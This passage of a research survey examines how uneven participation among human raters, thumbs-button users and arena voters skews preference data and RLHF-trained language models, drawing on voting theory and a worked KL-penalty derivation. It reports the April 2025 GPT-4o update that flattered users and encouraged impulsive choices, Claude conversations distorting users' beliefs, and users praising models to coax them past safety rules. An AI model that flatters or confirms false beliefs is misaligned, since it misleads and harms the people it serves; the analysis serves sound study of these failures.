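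The OpenAssistant organisers let volunteers abstain, and told them not to rate a reply if they were unsure whether it was accurate. This keeps guesses out of the data, but the remaining ratings come only from people who felt sure. If confidence is related to opinion, the combined ratings are still skewed.

People without firm opinions may not choose evenly between the options. In a second dataset, on how harmful various requests to an AI would be, Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent raters also gave lower harm scores (a correlation of −0.65). Forced answers might therefore make a total more permissive as well as noisier. But part of the correlation could come from the scale, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

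### Repetition and fatigue

A voter fills in one ballot per election, but a rater may judge hundreds of pairs. OpenAssistant's volunteers were mostly glad to have taken part, but 41% of survey respondents found the tasks repetitive. If raters become less careful as they go on, e will be higher for later labels, and most of those come from the raters who label the most.

Code review again provides the best records. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests over about seven months. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The typical size of the pull requests stayed the same.

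Yu and colleagues think the reviewers had got into the habit of approving AI-written code with less inspection. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less. However, the AI agents received updates during the study, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality. If the code improved, more approvals and fewer comments would be a sensible response. The median response time also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but most of that was probably waiting time.

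An eye-tracking study, *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), found that programmers spent longer on code labelled as AI-written but read it about as thoroughly as unlabelled code. The study tested the effect of a label, not of months of repetition, so it does not contradict Yu and colleagues. Its finding is another reason not to treat reading time as a measure of care.

Fatigue might also change what raters prefer. Long exposure to stressful or distressing material could shift their preferences, perhaps towards answers with a different emotional tone, though this is only a hypothesis so far. Raters under the same conditions might shift in the same direction, so averaging their labels would not remove the effect. Rain on election day may similarly move many voters' choices the same way. A company could test the hypothesis by giving the same pairs to randomly chosen raters at the start and end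 of a work shift, then comparing which answers they choose and how often they contradict themselves.

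## Thumbs buttons and public model arenas: unpaid ratings from users

Unlike hired raters, chatbot users can skip rating answers, and they usually do. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) measured how often people rate the answers of Cider Chat, an assistant inside the software that Google's programmers use to write code. They randomly sampled 372 people who had each made more than ten requests over nine weeks in spring 2025. These people made about 36,000 requests in 6,300 conversations and clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 answers (0.6%), in about 120 conversations (2%).

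At least 252 of the 372 users in the sample never clicked a rating button, even if every rated conversation came from a different person. Nam and colleagues think people have too little reason to interrupt their work to give a rating. The sample left out roughly the less active half of users, so it does not show how often casual users click.

At a participation rate of 0.6%, the square root in Meng's equation is about 13. If half of all answers please the user, and the correlation between rating an answer and being pleased with it is only 0.01, the share of pleasing answers estimated from the thumbs data would be off by about 6 percentage points.

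The quality of an answer can also affect who rates it, because a bad one may irritate someone into clicking. Suppose one answer in ten disappoints, and users click on 2% of disappointing answers but only 0.4% of the others. The overall rate would be 0.56%, close to the one at Google, but 36% of the clicks would be thumbs-down. If a second model disappointed users 15% of the time, 47% of its clicks would be thumbs-down. Both figures greatly overstate how often users were disappointed, but they rank the two models correctly. A developer can use thumbs feedback to compare models if people react to both in the same way. The comparison fails if one model's faults annoy people and the other's go unnoticed.

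### Ratings of conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, gives some idea of which conversations people rate. The researchers looked for conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over their personal decisions. They analysed 1.5 million ordinary conversations from one week in December 2025. To study changes over time, they used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, because Anthropic keeps rated conversations for longer.

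The researchers warn that rated conversations differ from ordinary ones and may include more problematic ones. The share of rated conversations with these risks rose over the year, especially from about June 2025, but the researchers could not tell why. Users might have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or more vulnerable people might have started giving feedback.

The mix of ratings could also have changed because the model improved. Suppose users send 100 ratings about plain mistakes and five about risky personal advice. If the model then makes half as many mistakes, users send only 50 ratings about them, and the share about risky advice rises from 5% to 9%, even though neither the advice nor users' willingness to rate it has changed.

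Across all subjects, users gave risky conversations a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. The share was also above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. It was well below average when there were signs, often statements of regret, that users had acted against their own values or judgement. People may therefore rate harmful advice highly until they notice the harm. Sharma and colleagues had no ratings of alternative answers to the same messages, so they could not show that users would have preferred the risky answer in a direct comparison.

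### What users say in their messages

People who ignore the buttons often react in their next message. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the tone of the programmers' messages and found a positive or negative reaction in about 8% of them, more than 13 times the rate of thumbs feedback. About seven in eight of these reactions were negative. The model's classifications matched human judgement in 75% of the cases the researchers checked.

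Feedback is far more common when it is defined more broadly. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) also counted rephrased requests, corrections and requests for clarification. They examined 34 conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats by people who got free chatbot access in return for sharing their data. In 30 of the 34, the user's second message contained feedback, but praise was rare.

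Praise was also a questionable sign of quality. Messages whose answers drew praise were slightly more toxic than random ones, and some users praised the model for complying with inappropriate requests. When Liu and colleagues used users' complaints to train another model, that model improved on a test with short questions but not on one with longer, more complex tasks.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that such results underestimate the value of complaints. They took 1,000 complaints from real conversations and asked two models to improve the answers, once with the complaint and once without it. Including the complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one.

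Part of this gain is built into the test, because the automatic scoring measured whether the new answer dealt with the complaint, and only one version of the model had seen the complaint. The scoring also agreed only weakly with human checks on these conversations. But the researchers also found gains in a cleaner test, where they had put errors into good answers. The larger model corrected 96% of the errors with feedback and 86% without it, while the smaller model corrected 78% with feedback and 43% without it.

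AI judges often missed the improvement. In cases from the real conversations where only the answer written with feedback fixed the problem, the judge preferred that answer 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. A developer who replaced users' complaints with an AI judge's ratings would therefore lose some information. The judge might miss the same problems as the model it was judging.

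These results concern written complaints, in which users can explain what is wrong, while a thumbs-down shows only that something is wrong. But a written complaint may not apply to every user. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is describing their own needs. Don-Yehiya and colleagues judged that only 48% of the complaints would apply to every user who asked the same question.

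Written feedback comes only from people who continue the conversation. About a third of the conversations at Google ended after a single request, so there was no second message to analyse. Some of those users had probably got what they needed, while others may have given up. Nam and colleagues also found that people who stopped using the assistant had written somewhat more negative messages beforehand, although the correlation was weak. If unhappy users leave, later feedback comes increasingly from users satisfied enough to stay.

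### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By April 27, the company had recognized the problem and changed the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. The next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

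OpenAI believes the problem came from several changes that had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. One change was the new reward based on thumbs feedback, which OpenAI says can favor more agreeable answers. Others involved fresher data and the model's memory of past conversations. OpenAI did not estimate how much each change contributed.

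Users had liked the new version in a small trial before the release, but some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. The company had no specific test for flattery at that stage and gave more weight to the users' response, a decision it later called wrong.

The case suggests that ratings from users can help push a model in a harmful direction. It does not show that the users who gave ratings differed from those who didn't. Flattery may appeal to most people, in which case ratings from every user would have had the same effect.

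A third possibility is that flattery makes people more likely to click. Suppose a plain answer pleases 60% of users and a flattering one pleases 40%. Pleased users click thumbs-up 1% of the time on the plain answer but 3% of the time on the flattering one, because it delights them. Displeased users click thumbs-down 0.5% of the time on either. Thumbs-up would then make up 80% of the flattering answer's ratings and 75% of the plain one's, although more people like the plain one. This would be a participation skew even if frequent clickers had the same tastes as everyone else.

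To tell these explanations apart, OpenAI could show a random sample of users a plain and a flattering answer to the same messages and ask every user in the sample to choose between them. It could then compare the choices of users who often click the thumbs buttons with the choices of users who never do.

| Explanation | People who often click | People who never click |
|---|---|---|
| People who click have different tastes | Prefer the flattering answer | Prefer the plain answer |
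| Flattery makes people click | Prefer the plain answer | Prefer the plain answer |
| Most people like flattery | Prefer the flattering answer | Prefer the flattering answer |

The survey would need responses from nearly everyone in the sample, perhaps in exchange for pay, or it would have the same problem as the buttons. Asking people again a month later would show whether flattery still appeals to them. If it did, their preference would be harder to dismiss as a mistake, though a developer might still have good reasons not to satisfy it.

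The results of OpenAI's trial might also help. They included thumbs feedback and choices between pairs of answers, which come only from users who respond, and patterns of use, which cover everyone in the trial. If users who gave no feedback also used the new version more, that would suggest it appealed to users generally. OpenAI has said only that the trial seemed favourable overall.

Anthropic's data do not settle the question either. The high ratings for risky conversations came only from people who chose to rate. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 artificial prompts, it neither clearly favored nor opposed the risky answers, whereas the thumbs data would suggest a clear preference for them. Different raters could explain this difference, but so could different instructions or the artificial prompts.

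After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would test for flattery before releasing a model and could block a release because of testers' concerns. It also planned to let some interested users try certain models early and comment on them. That may help find faults, but it selects for people who are keen to give feedback. If their tastes differ from other users', their approval would be a poor predictor of how others will react.

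### Public arenas

Some websites, called "arenas", let visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The French government opened one, compar:IA, in October 2024, mainly because there was little public preference data in French. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the site had recorded over 300,000 visitors, 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes by February 2026.

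That is about 42 votes for every 100 prompts, compared with 0.6 clicks for every 100 requests at Google. The two sites serve different purposes, but the design of compar:IA probably encourages voting. After voting, people learn which models they talked to and see an estimate of the energy used. This satisfies their curiosity, which is a private benefit like the D in the voting inequality. The site offers no pay or badges and, unlike OpenAssistant, does not rank its users.

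Even a high voting rate among visitors leaves out people who never visit. Termignon and colleagues think that their users are more interested in AI and digital tools than the general public, and that outreach through schools and other institutions adds to this difference. Natural science, technology and education account for about 32% of prompt topics. Work-related questions are probably underrepresented because the project may publish anything people type.

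Visitors only have to tick a consent box and don't need an account. This makes it easier to take part, but it leaves the project with no data on its users' ages, occupations or education. The project therefore cannot measure how far they differ from French speakers in general, or reweight the votes to correct for the difference. Asking for these details might make the votes easier to interpret but put some people off voting.

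Outreach could also quickly change who votes. A national programme for digital skills has added compar:IA to its AI course and expected more than 1.5 million students to use the site in 2026. If one in ten of them voted once, they would add 150,000 votes, more than half the number the site collected in its first 16 months. A teacher or a course spares these students most of the effort of taking part, while everyone else still has to find the site themselves.

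Termignon and colleagues do not report how the votes are spread across users or whether the site limits repeat voting. The average is less than one vote per visitor, which could mean that most visitors voted once or that 5% of them cast 17 votes each. The site keeps only short-term session identifiers, so someone who returns later may look like a new visitor.

With 104 models and two in every comparison, the average model has taken part in about 4,800 votes. One person would need to vote on an average model 48 times to supply 1% of its votes, but far fewer times for a model that had just joined. Hiding the models' names makes it harder to favor one deliberately, because a voter would first have to recognize it from its answers. But a frequent voter's general tastes, such as a liking for long or confident answers, still count many times.

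LMArena (originally Chatbot Arena, now Arena) is the best-known site of this kind and supplied the original code for compar:IA. Its participants write mostly in English. French made up 1.5% of an early public dataset of a million conversations, compared with 89% of prompts on compar:IA. Both sites use the Bradley-Terry model to turn votes into rankings, so the rankings depend on who votes and what they ask.

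Many people use an arena to test models rather than to get something done. Liu and colleagues found that the early LMArena conversations were shorter than those in WildChat and contained more unusual or poorly defined tasks. Some users praised a model to encourage it to break its safety rules. Even if an arena's voters represented the public perfectly, their votes could still be a poor measure of how well a model handles everyday work.

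### Do people who bother to rate deserve more weight?

Unequal participation may carry useful information as well as error, because people who take the trouble to vote or rate may care more about the outcome. If a large group barely prefers X and a small group strongly prefers Y, perhaps the smaller group should win. Voluntary participation might reflect this difference in strength of preference, which counting everyone equally would ignore.

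Krishna and Morgan (2015), in *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare*, formalize this argument mathematically. In their model, people differ in how much they value the result and in what voting costs them. They prove that, under certain conditions, a large election makes the utilitarian choice, which is the side with the greater total value (the number of its supporters multiplied by how much they care on average).

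An earlier draft from 2012 sets out the reasoning. A person votes if

pv > c,

which is the voting inequality without the duty term, with v for how much the person values winning. If costs are spread evenly from zero upwards, someone who cares twice as much is twice as likely to vote. The number of votes for each side is then proportional to its total value multiplied by p, the chance of deciding the result.

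The value of p differs slightly between the two sides. An extra vote for the side that is behind is more likely to change the result, which encourages that side's supporters to turn out. But this effect cannot put the side with less total value ahead. If that side were ahead, its supporters would have a smaller chance of deciding the result as well as less total value, so it would receive fewer votes and could not be ahead.

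The result does not require costs to be spread evenly if the electorate is large. The chance of deciding the outcome is then so small that only people with very low costs vote, and almost any smooth distribution is nearly even within such a narrow range. The result does require that some people's costs are close to zero, and that costs are unrelated to which side people support and how much they care.

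In the following example, 90% of a million people prefer X, but each supporter of Y cares 12 times as much. The figures leave out the small difference in p between the two sides.

| | Supporters of X | Supporters of Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 900,000 | 100,000 | X, if everyone votes |
| Value to each person | 1 | 12 | |
| Total value | 900,000 | 1,200,000 | Y, by total value |
| Votes when costs are the same | 900 | 1,200 | Y |
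| Votes when voting costs Y's supporters twice as much | 900 | 600 | X |

When voting costs are equal, voluntary voting chooses Y, which has the greater total value. If voting costs Y's supporters twice as much, only half as many of them vote and X wins, although nobody's preferences have changed. Each group's influence now depends on its total value divided by its cost. Low turnout could mean a group doesn't care much or that voting is hard for it, and it is impossible to tell which from the vote totals alone.

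In *A unified analysis of rational voting with private values and group-specific costs*, Taylor and Yildirim (2010) study elections in which the two sides face different voting costs. As the electorate grows, the result comes to depend only on the people in each group with the lowest costs. These people may be unusual in other ways too. On a rating site, they might be students with free time or enthusiasts who already have the page open.

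The utilitarian result can also fail when everyone faces the same cost. Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada (2017), in *Assessment Voting in Large Electorates*, review models in which both sides are equally likely to win, however many people support each. Supporters of the smaller side vote at a higher rate, which cancels out the larger side's advantage. In these models, the number of voters does not keep growing with the population. Krishna and Morgan avoid this outcome because some people in their model can vote at almost no cost.

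Having some people who always vote does not guarantee that the majority's choice wins. In *No Midcost Democracy* (2025), Gersbach, Schichl and Tejada assume that some voters always take part and that everyone else votes only if it seems worth the cost. The majority's choice wins if voting costs are either very low or high. At intermediate costs, the model also allows an outcome in which each side is equally likely to win. When costs are high, only the committed voters take part, and the majority wins because the model assumes that they are representative of the population. If they were not, the minority's choice could win every time costs were high.

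### What a click measures

Krishna and Morgan's argument applies poorly to thumbs feedback. Their voters take part to affect the result, whereas people who click are probably just expressing gratitude or annoyance. A doctor who depends on accurate answers has a lot at stake but may never click, while someone who enjoyed a joke might click at once.

Clicking doesn't seem to be a good measure of strong feeling either. In about 2,900 messages in the Google data, users reacted positively or negatively to the previous answer, but they had clicked a thumbs button on only 32 of those answers, or about 1%, compared with about 0.5% of all other answers. Users were therefore only about twice as likely to click when they also expressed a reaction in words. The true difference may be larger, since the automatic classification made mistakes and could not detect the feelings of users who sent no further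 message.

Each click also counts the same, whether the person is mildly pleased or furious. Strong feelings can affect the total only by making people click more often, which free time or habit can also do. Someone who votes ten times on an arena might care about AI quality or just like trying out new models.

Even a perfect measure of preference strength would not settle who deserves more weight. The utilitarian calculation counts every preference by its strength, including a strong wish to have a false belief confirmed. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues examined, some users repeatedly asked Claude to confirm that people were conspiring against them. Their seemingly strong desire for agreement is a poor reason to train a model to agree with everyone. Having a strong preference about one's own conversation is also different from having a claim on how a model should treat millions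 of other people.

Developers who want to know how much people care could ask a random sample of users how much better one answer is than another, or give each person a fixed number of points to divide among several comparisons. The limit on points would stop people with more free time from gaining extra influence, but the points would still measure only how much each person cares about one comparison relative to the others.

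Developers could also randomly vary how much effort rating takes. A chatbot could ask for a rating after some answers and show only the usual small buttons after others. The developer could then compare the two sets of ratings, much as the studies of polling places compared neighbours with short and long trips. A difference in the overall ratings would show that the effort, or the request itself, affects them. If the overall ratings matched, the people who responded only when asked would probably have similar views to those who rate anyway. The views of people who ignored even a direct request would remain unknown.

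## How far groups of raters disagree, and how that reaches the model

People who never rate leave no record of what they would have chosen, but researchers can pay many kinds of people to judge AI answers and compare the groups. The more the groups differ, the more uneven participation can skew a total. The measured differences depend heavily on the kind of question.

### Everyday help and style

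*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports on 1,500 people born in 75 countries who talked to 21 models in late 2023 and scored their answers. Beforehand, participants rated how important various qualities of a model were to them, from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness each averaged between 86 and 89. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged only 54, and those ratings varied widely. People from very different places therefore agreed that they wanted correct and useful answers, though they might still disagree about which answers those were.

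*Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) compared demographic groups in the same survey. The groups differed most in how important they considered values, creativity, safety and diversity. For example, Black and African participants tended to give more weight to creativity and personalisation than others.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found little difference between people of different nationalities, ages and genders on questions about how to behave. Ten people read each of many short scenarios and chose the better of two actions, one of which showed a particular trait. Across about 23,000 answers, the groups chose that action about equally often. They could still have disagreed on individual scenarios, since differences in opposite directions would cancel out in the average.

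The largest comparison covers ordinary chatbot use. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. Each person chose a topic, sent the same messages to two unnamed models and then picked the better one or declared a tie. Most conversations were requests for information, often about health, sport, technology or cooking. (All three researchers work for the recruitment website Prolific, which has an interest in showing that the choice of participants matters.)

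Age divided people more than politics or ethnicity did. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places out of 28, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it ranked second among the younger group and tenth among the older.

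Ranks can exaggerate the differences between models. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a few extra votes could move one of them several places. Calculating a skew requires the percentage of each age group that preferred one model to another, which the ranks don't show.

Older people were also less likely to see a difference in how well the models did the task. Among those aged 55 and over, 39% of these judgements were ties, compared with 32% in the youngest group. For communication style, between 17 and 20% were ties at every age. This suggests that people of all ages notice differences in style about equally, though they may prefer different styles.

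### Politics and values

Political questions produce much larger differences, depending on how the model answers. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 7,434 Americans gave their positions on four of 20 divisive issues, such as abortion and gun control. They then read one AI answer on each issue and said how strongly they approved of it. The researchers converted these approval ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Some answers came from models with minimal instructions (their "default" answers). For others, the researchers told GPT to argue for one side or to give each side a paragraph.

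| Answer | Average approval on the conservative side | Average approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT's default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude's default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok's default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT giving both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The mix of raters hardly affects the balanced answer's score, because both sides approve of it almost equally. In a pool split evenly between the two sides, the balanced answer averages 0.685 and GPT's default averages 0.66. The default scores higher than the balanced answer only if more than about 73% of the raters are on the liberal side. An answer that argues for one side scores higher than the balanced one if about 78% of the raters are on that side. A developer choosing among these answers by average approval would therefore pick the balanced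 one even with a fairly lopsided pool.

That margin of safety is an average over 20 issues, and it is much smaller on some of them. On abortion, conservatives gave the balanced answer 26% less approval than an answer that took their side. One participant objected to a balanced answer about school vouchers, saying there were not two sides to consider. Stray and colleagues chose issues that especially divide Americans, so the differences are probably near the upper end of what a developer would encounter.

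Differences in values can also appear in requests that aren't about politics. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a Meta survey of 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The 60 prompts were everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel. For each, participants chose among four answers, three of which the researchers had selected to express different values. For instance, someone grieving might prefer a reply that mentions their faith or one that does not.

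In all five countries, people's choices centred on the balanced answers, but many people leaned clearly towards traditional or secular values, and towards security or self-expression. The 21 AI models tested were much more alike. Nearly all their English answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, a range that included only 41% of the human scores. Because views vary so much within each country, hiring raters from every country would not by itself ensure that a pool reflected the range of views.

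### Harm and offence

Groups differ moderately in their judgements of harm, and which groups differ depends on the question. Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five answers to prompts about gender for *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (AAAI 2026). The answers came from a model without safety filters, so many were likely to be objectionable.

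Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression on a five-point scale and most likely describe the odds of giving a higher rating. If half of women rated an answer above some point on the scale, 18% lower odds would mean that about 45% of men did. Likewise, 44% higher odds would raise the share from 50% to 59%.

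The study found no clear political or ethnic differences in toxicity ratings, and helpfulness ratings differed clearly only by age. The odds of giving a higher helpfulness rating were about 41% lower for participants aged 51 to 60 than for those aged 18 to 30. Ratings from a pool with too few older people could therefore overstate a model's helpfulness but still measure its toxicity well.

A smaller study, *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (Candello, Azmat and colleagues, 2025), found no significant overall differences between groups of raters. In it, 57 employees of one multinational company compared potentially harmful AI answers with versions that another model had rewritten to remove the harm. They preferred the rewritten version in 67% of 684 judgements. The figure was 69% for native English speakers and 64% for others, with the same split between people in the Americas and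 people elsewhere. Experience with AI or annotation also made no significant difference to the overall preference.

With so few people, the study could easily have missed a difference that matters. Even if all 684 judgements were independent, the margin of error for the language gap would run from about −3 to +12 percentage points, and the true margin is wider because each person made several judgements. When Candello and colleagues looked only at judgements of fairness, language and location did have significant effects, including a large difference that the overall average had hidden. Non-native speakers were 85% less likely to choose the rewritten version. If that figure also refers to odds, native speakers chose the rewritten version roughly 96% of the time and non-native speakers roughly 77%.

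All these studies compare groups of people who agreed to take part. Participation costs may also differ between people in the same group, such as a nurse on night shifts and a student of the same age, who may also judge answers differently. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity within each group and found values between 0.33 and 0.44, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With so much disagreement inside each group, a pool of raters could match the population's age, gender and politics and still differ from it in opinion.

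### Training on different groups' feedback

Kirk and colleagues tested what happens when a limited group chooses a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew panels from their US sample, let each panel's ratings select one of the 21 models, and checked how well other people liked the choice. Panels of 100 men tended to choose models that the whole sample liked less than those chosen by mixed panels of 100. Panels of 100 White people tended to choose slightly better than mixed panels for the sample as a whole, but worse for people who were not White. No panel could have pleased everyone, because even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a person's favourite among the few models that person saw.

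Ali and colleagues also trained models on each group's ratings. They used direct preference optimization on seven models, with equal amounts of feedback from the two groups in each comparison. An AI judge, which agreed with human experts 85% of the time, then scored the results.

Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. All three differences were statistically clear. The last two appeared even though conservatives and Black participants had given higher ratings for emotional awareness than liberals and White participants had. Stricter raters may give a model more to correct, but the experiment did not test this.

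Training on everyone's feedback reduced toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference between women's and men's feedback. Each comparison also replaced one group's feedback entirely with another's. If the effect is proportional to a group's share of the labels, raising women's share from 50% to 80% would lower toxicity by only about 0.01.

How the researchers combined conflicting ratings mattered more than whether the ratings came from men or women. Most answers had ratings from several people, and keeping all the ratings gave the reduction of 0.242. Treating each answer as a small election and keeping only the majority's rating reduced toxicity by 0.158. Majority voting leaves fewer ratings to train on, but that cannot fully explain the smaller reduction, because averaging each answer's ratings leaves just as few and reduced toxicity by 0.229.

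Li and colleagues tested nine existing reward models on the PRISM data. For each model, they measured how often its scores favored the answer the participant preferred, then compared the groups of participants with the highest and lowest rates of agreement.

| Characteristic | Gap in agreement across the nine reward models |
|---|---|
| Gender | 0.8 to 5.6 points |
| Age | 1.0 to 5.4 points |
| Location | 2.7 to 8.1 points |
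| Ethnicity | 3.5 to 8.4 points |
| Religion | 7.8 to 16.1 points |

The religion gaps probably look larger than they are. When there are many small groups, the highest and lowest will be far apart partly by chance, and for one reward model a religion gap of 10.1 points was not statistically significant. Participants also wrote their own prompts, so a reward model might agree less with one group because people in that group asked harder or more controversial questions. Li and colleagues suggest that uneven recruitment of raters caused some of the gaps, but they did not know who had supplied the labels for these reward models, so their audit shows that the models serve some groups better than others without showing that unequal participation is the reason.

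Labels can also miss a group's views because none of the answers raters choose from expresses them, much as voters cannot elect someone who is not on the ballot. When Zhang and colleagues had models write four answers to a prompt in the usual way, 15% of the sets included one expressing traditional values. That rose to 60% when they asked for four answers with diverse values.

The researchers then used an AI judge to imitate raters who always favored one set of values, and trained models on its choices. Training on answers written in the usual way hardly moved the models towards those values. After training on diverse answers, the models expressed the favored values better than the original models did in about 70 to 90% of comparisons. If all the answers are alike, recruiting the missing raters would change little, because they would have no differences to choose between.

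### From a pooled share to the model's behaviour

When the answers do differ, a skew in the labels can grow during training. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, analyse the mathematics, which is simple for two answers, X and Y. Let s be the share of all labels that favor X. The Bradley-Terry model fits these labels best when its predicted probability equals s, which requires

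r(X) − r(Y) = ln(s / (1 − s)).

The right-hand side is the log-odds of the pooled share. It is zero if the labels are evenly split, positive if most favor X and negative if most favor Y.

Next, training adjusts p, the probability that the language model gives answer X. It seeks a high average reward but pays a penalty for moving away from p₀, the probability before this training. The quantity it maximises is, apart from a constant,

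p[r(X) − r(Y)] − β[p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))].

The second bracket is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The number β sets the size of the penalty, so 1/β can serve as a measure of training strength. At the maximum, a small change in p makes no difference to the total. Setting the derivative to zero gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) + [r(X) − r(Y)]/β.

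Training therefore adds the reward difference, divided by β, to the log-odds the model started with. If both answers were equally likely at the start, the first term on the right is zero and

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(X) − r(Y)]/β)).

In the earlier example, 52% of the population preferred X, but only 44.3% of participants did. The corresponding reward differences are 0.08 and −0.23, and the language model would behave as follows.

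| β | Chance of giving X with everyone's labels | Chance of giving X with the participants' labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 44% | 8 points |
| 0.5 | 54% | 39% | 15 points |
| 0.1 | 69% | 9% | 60 points |
| 0.05 | 83% | 1% | 82 points |

At β = 1, the model reproduces the pooled share, so the skew is unchanged. At β = 0.1, a 7.7-point skew in the labels becomes a 60-point difference in behaviour. The value of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Xiao and colleagues tested β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 in their experiments.

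An election for a single office resembles training as β approaches zero. A candidate with 52% of the vote wins the whole office, and one with 44.3% gets nothing. Similarly, Xiao and colleagues show that if 51% of raters prefer one answer, training with no penalty would in theory produce a model that always gives that answer. At β = 1, the model resembles a parliament with proportional representation, where each side's share of the seats matches its share of the votes.

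As in elections, the same skew matters far more when opinion is closely divided. Suppose 90% of the population preferred X and the labels showed 82.3%, again a skew of 7.7 points. At β = 0.1, a model trained on either figure would give X more than 99.9% of the time. Near an even split, training multiplies a small skew by about 1/β. At β = 0.1, a skew of 0.2 points, the effect of a Los Angeles-sized loss of voters in the earlier two-precinct example, would therefore move the model's behaviour by about 2 points.

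Small differences of opinion between groups can therefore be harmful. Suppose two groups are equally large, and 50% of one and 45% of the other prefer X. The true share is then 47.5%, and a model trained on it at β = 0.1 would give X 27% of the time. If the second group supplied only a fifth of the labels, the pooled share would be 49% and the model would give X 40% of the time. The groups differ by only 5 points, about as much as men and women do on toxicity, but uneven participation would change how often the model gives X by 13 points.

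### What the calculation assumes

The assumption that both answers start out equally likely is often wrong. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from two small language models, the starting model usually gave one answer a far higher probability than the other. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because each additional word lowers the probability of the whole answer.

A strong starting preference can hide a skew. If the model gave X 99% of the time before training, then at β = 1 it would give X 99.1% of the time with everyone's labels and 98.7% with the participants' labels. At β = 0.1, the figures would be 99.5% and 91%. The participants' preference for Y would no longer be enough to make Y the usual answer.

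The calculation also assumes that many people label the same pair and that the reward model learns their pooled share exactly. Many datasets have only one label for each prompt, so the reward model has to estimate the share from similar prompts. If different groups ask about different subjects, the model may learn one group's preferences in answers about cooking and another's in answers about religion, and then no single pooled share describes the whole dataset.

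Training also rarely reaches the exact maximum. Developers may stop early, which leaves the model closer to where it began and limits how much a skew can grow. Later training on other material can weaken or strengthen the effect. The figures in the table therefore describe what this step would do on its own if it ran to completion.

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the model's probabilities match the shares implied by the reward model whatever its starting point. In tests on one of the small models, this reduced their measure of the mismatch from 2.23 to 1.57. In the two-group example, a model trained with a perfect version of the method would give X 44.3% of the time. The method would stop training from enlarging the skew but would not remove the original 7.7 points, because the reward model would still learn only from the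 people who took part.

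## Correcting the totals when raters are known

If a developer knows that its raters differ from its target population, it may be able to correct their labels before training a model on them. In elections, the secret ballot rules out most such corrections, though it also makes it harder to buy votes or punish people for them. US voting records show who voted but not how, so even if officials know that few young people voted, they cannot tell which ballots came from them.

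Officials could still reweight by area, because they count votes by precinct. In the earlier two-precinct example, East lost a fifth of its voters, most of them Yes voters, and the county's Yes share fell from 50% to 46.7%. Counting each remaining East ballot as 1.25 votes would raise it only to 47.5%, because the people still voting in East no longer represent those who stopped. It would also break the rule that each ballot counts once. (Electing members by district has a similar effect without breaking that rule, since a district with low turnout still gets its own seat.)

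A developer can record which rater supplied each label. It can then cap the number of labels it uses from one person or give more weight to labels from groups that took part less.

### Caps and weights

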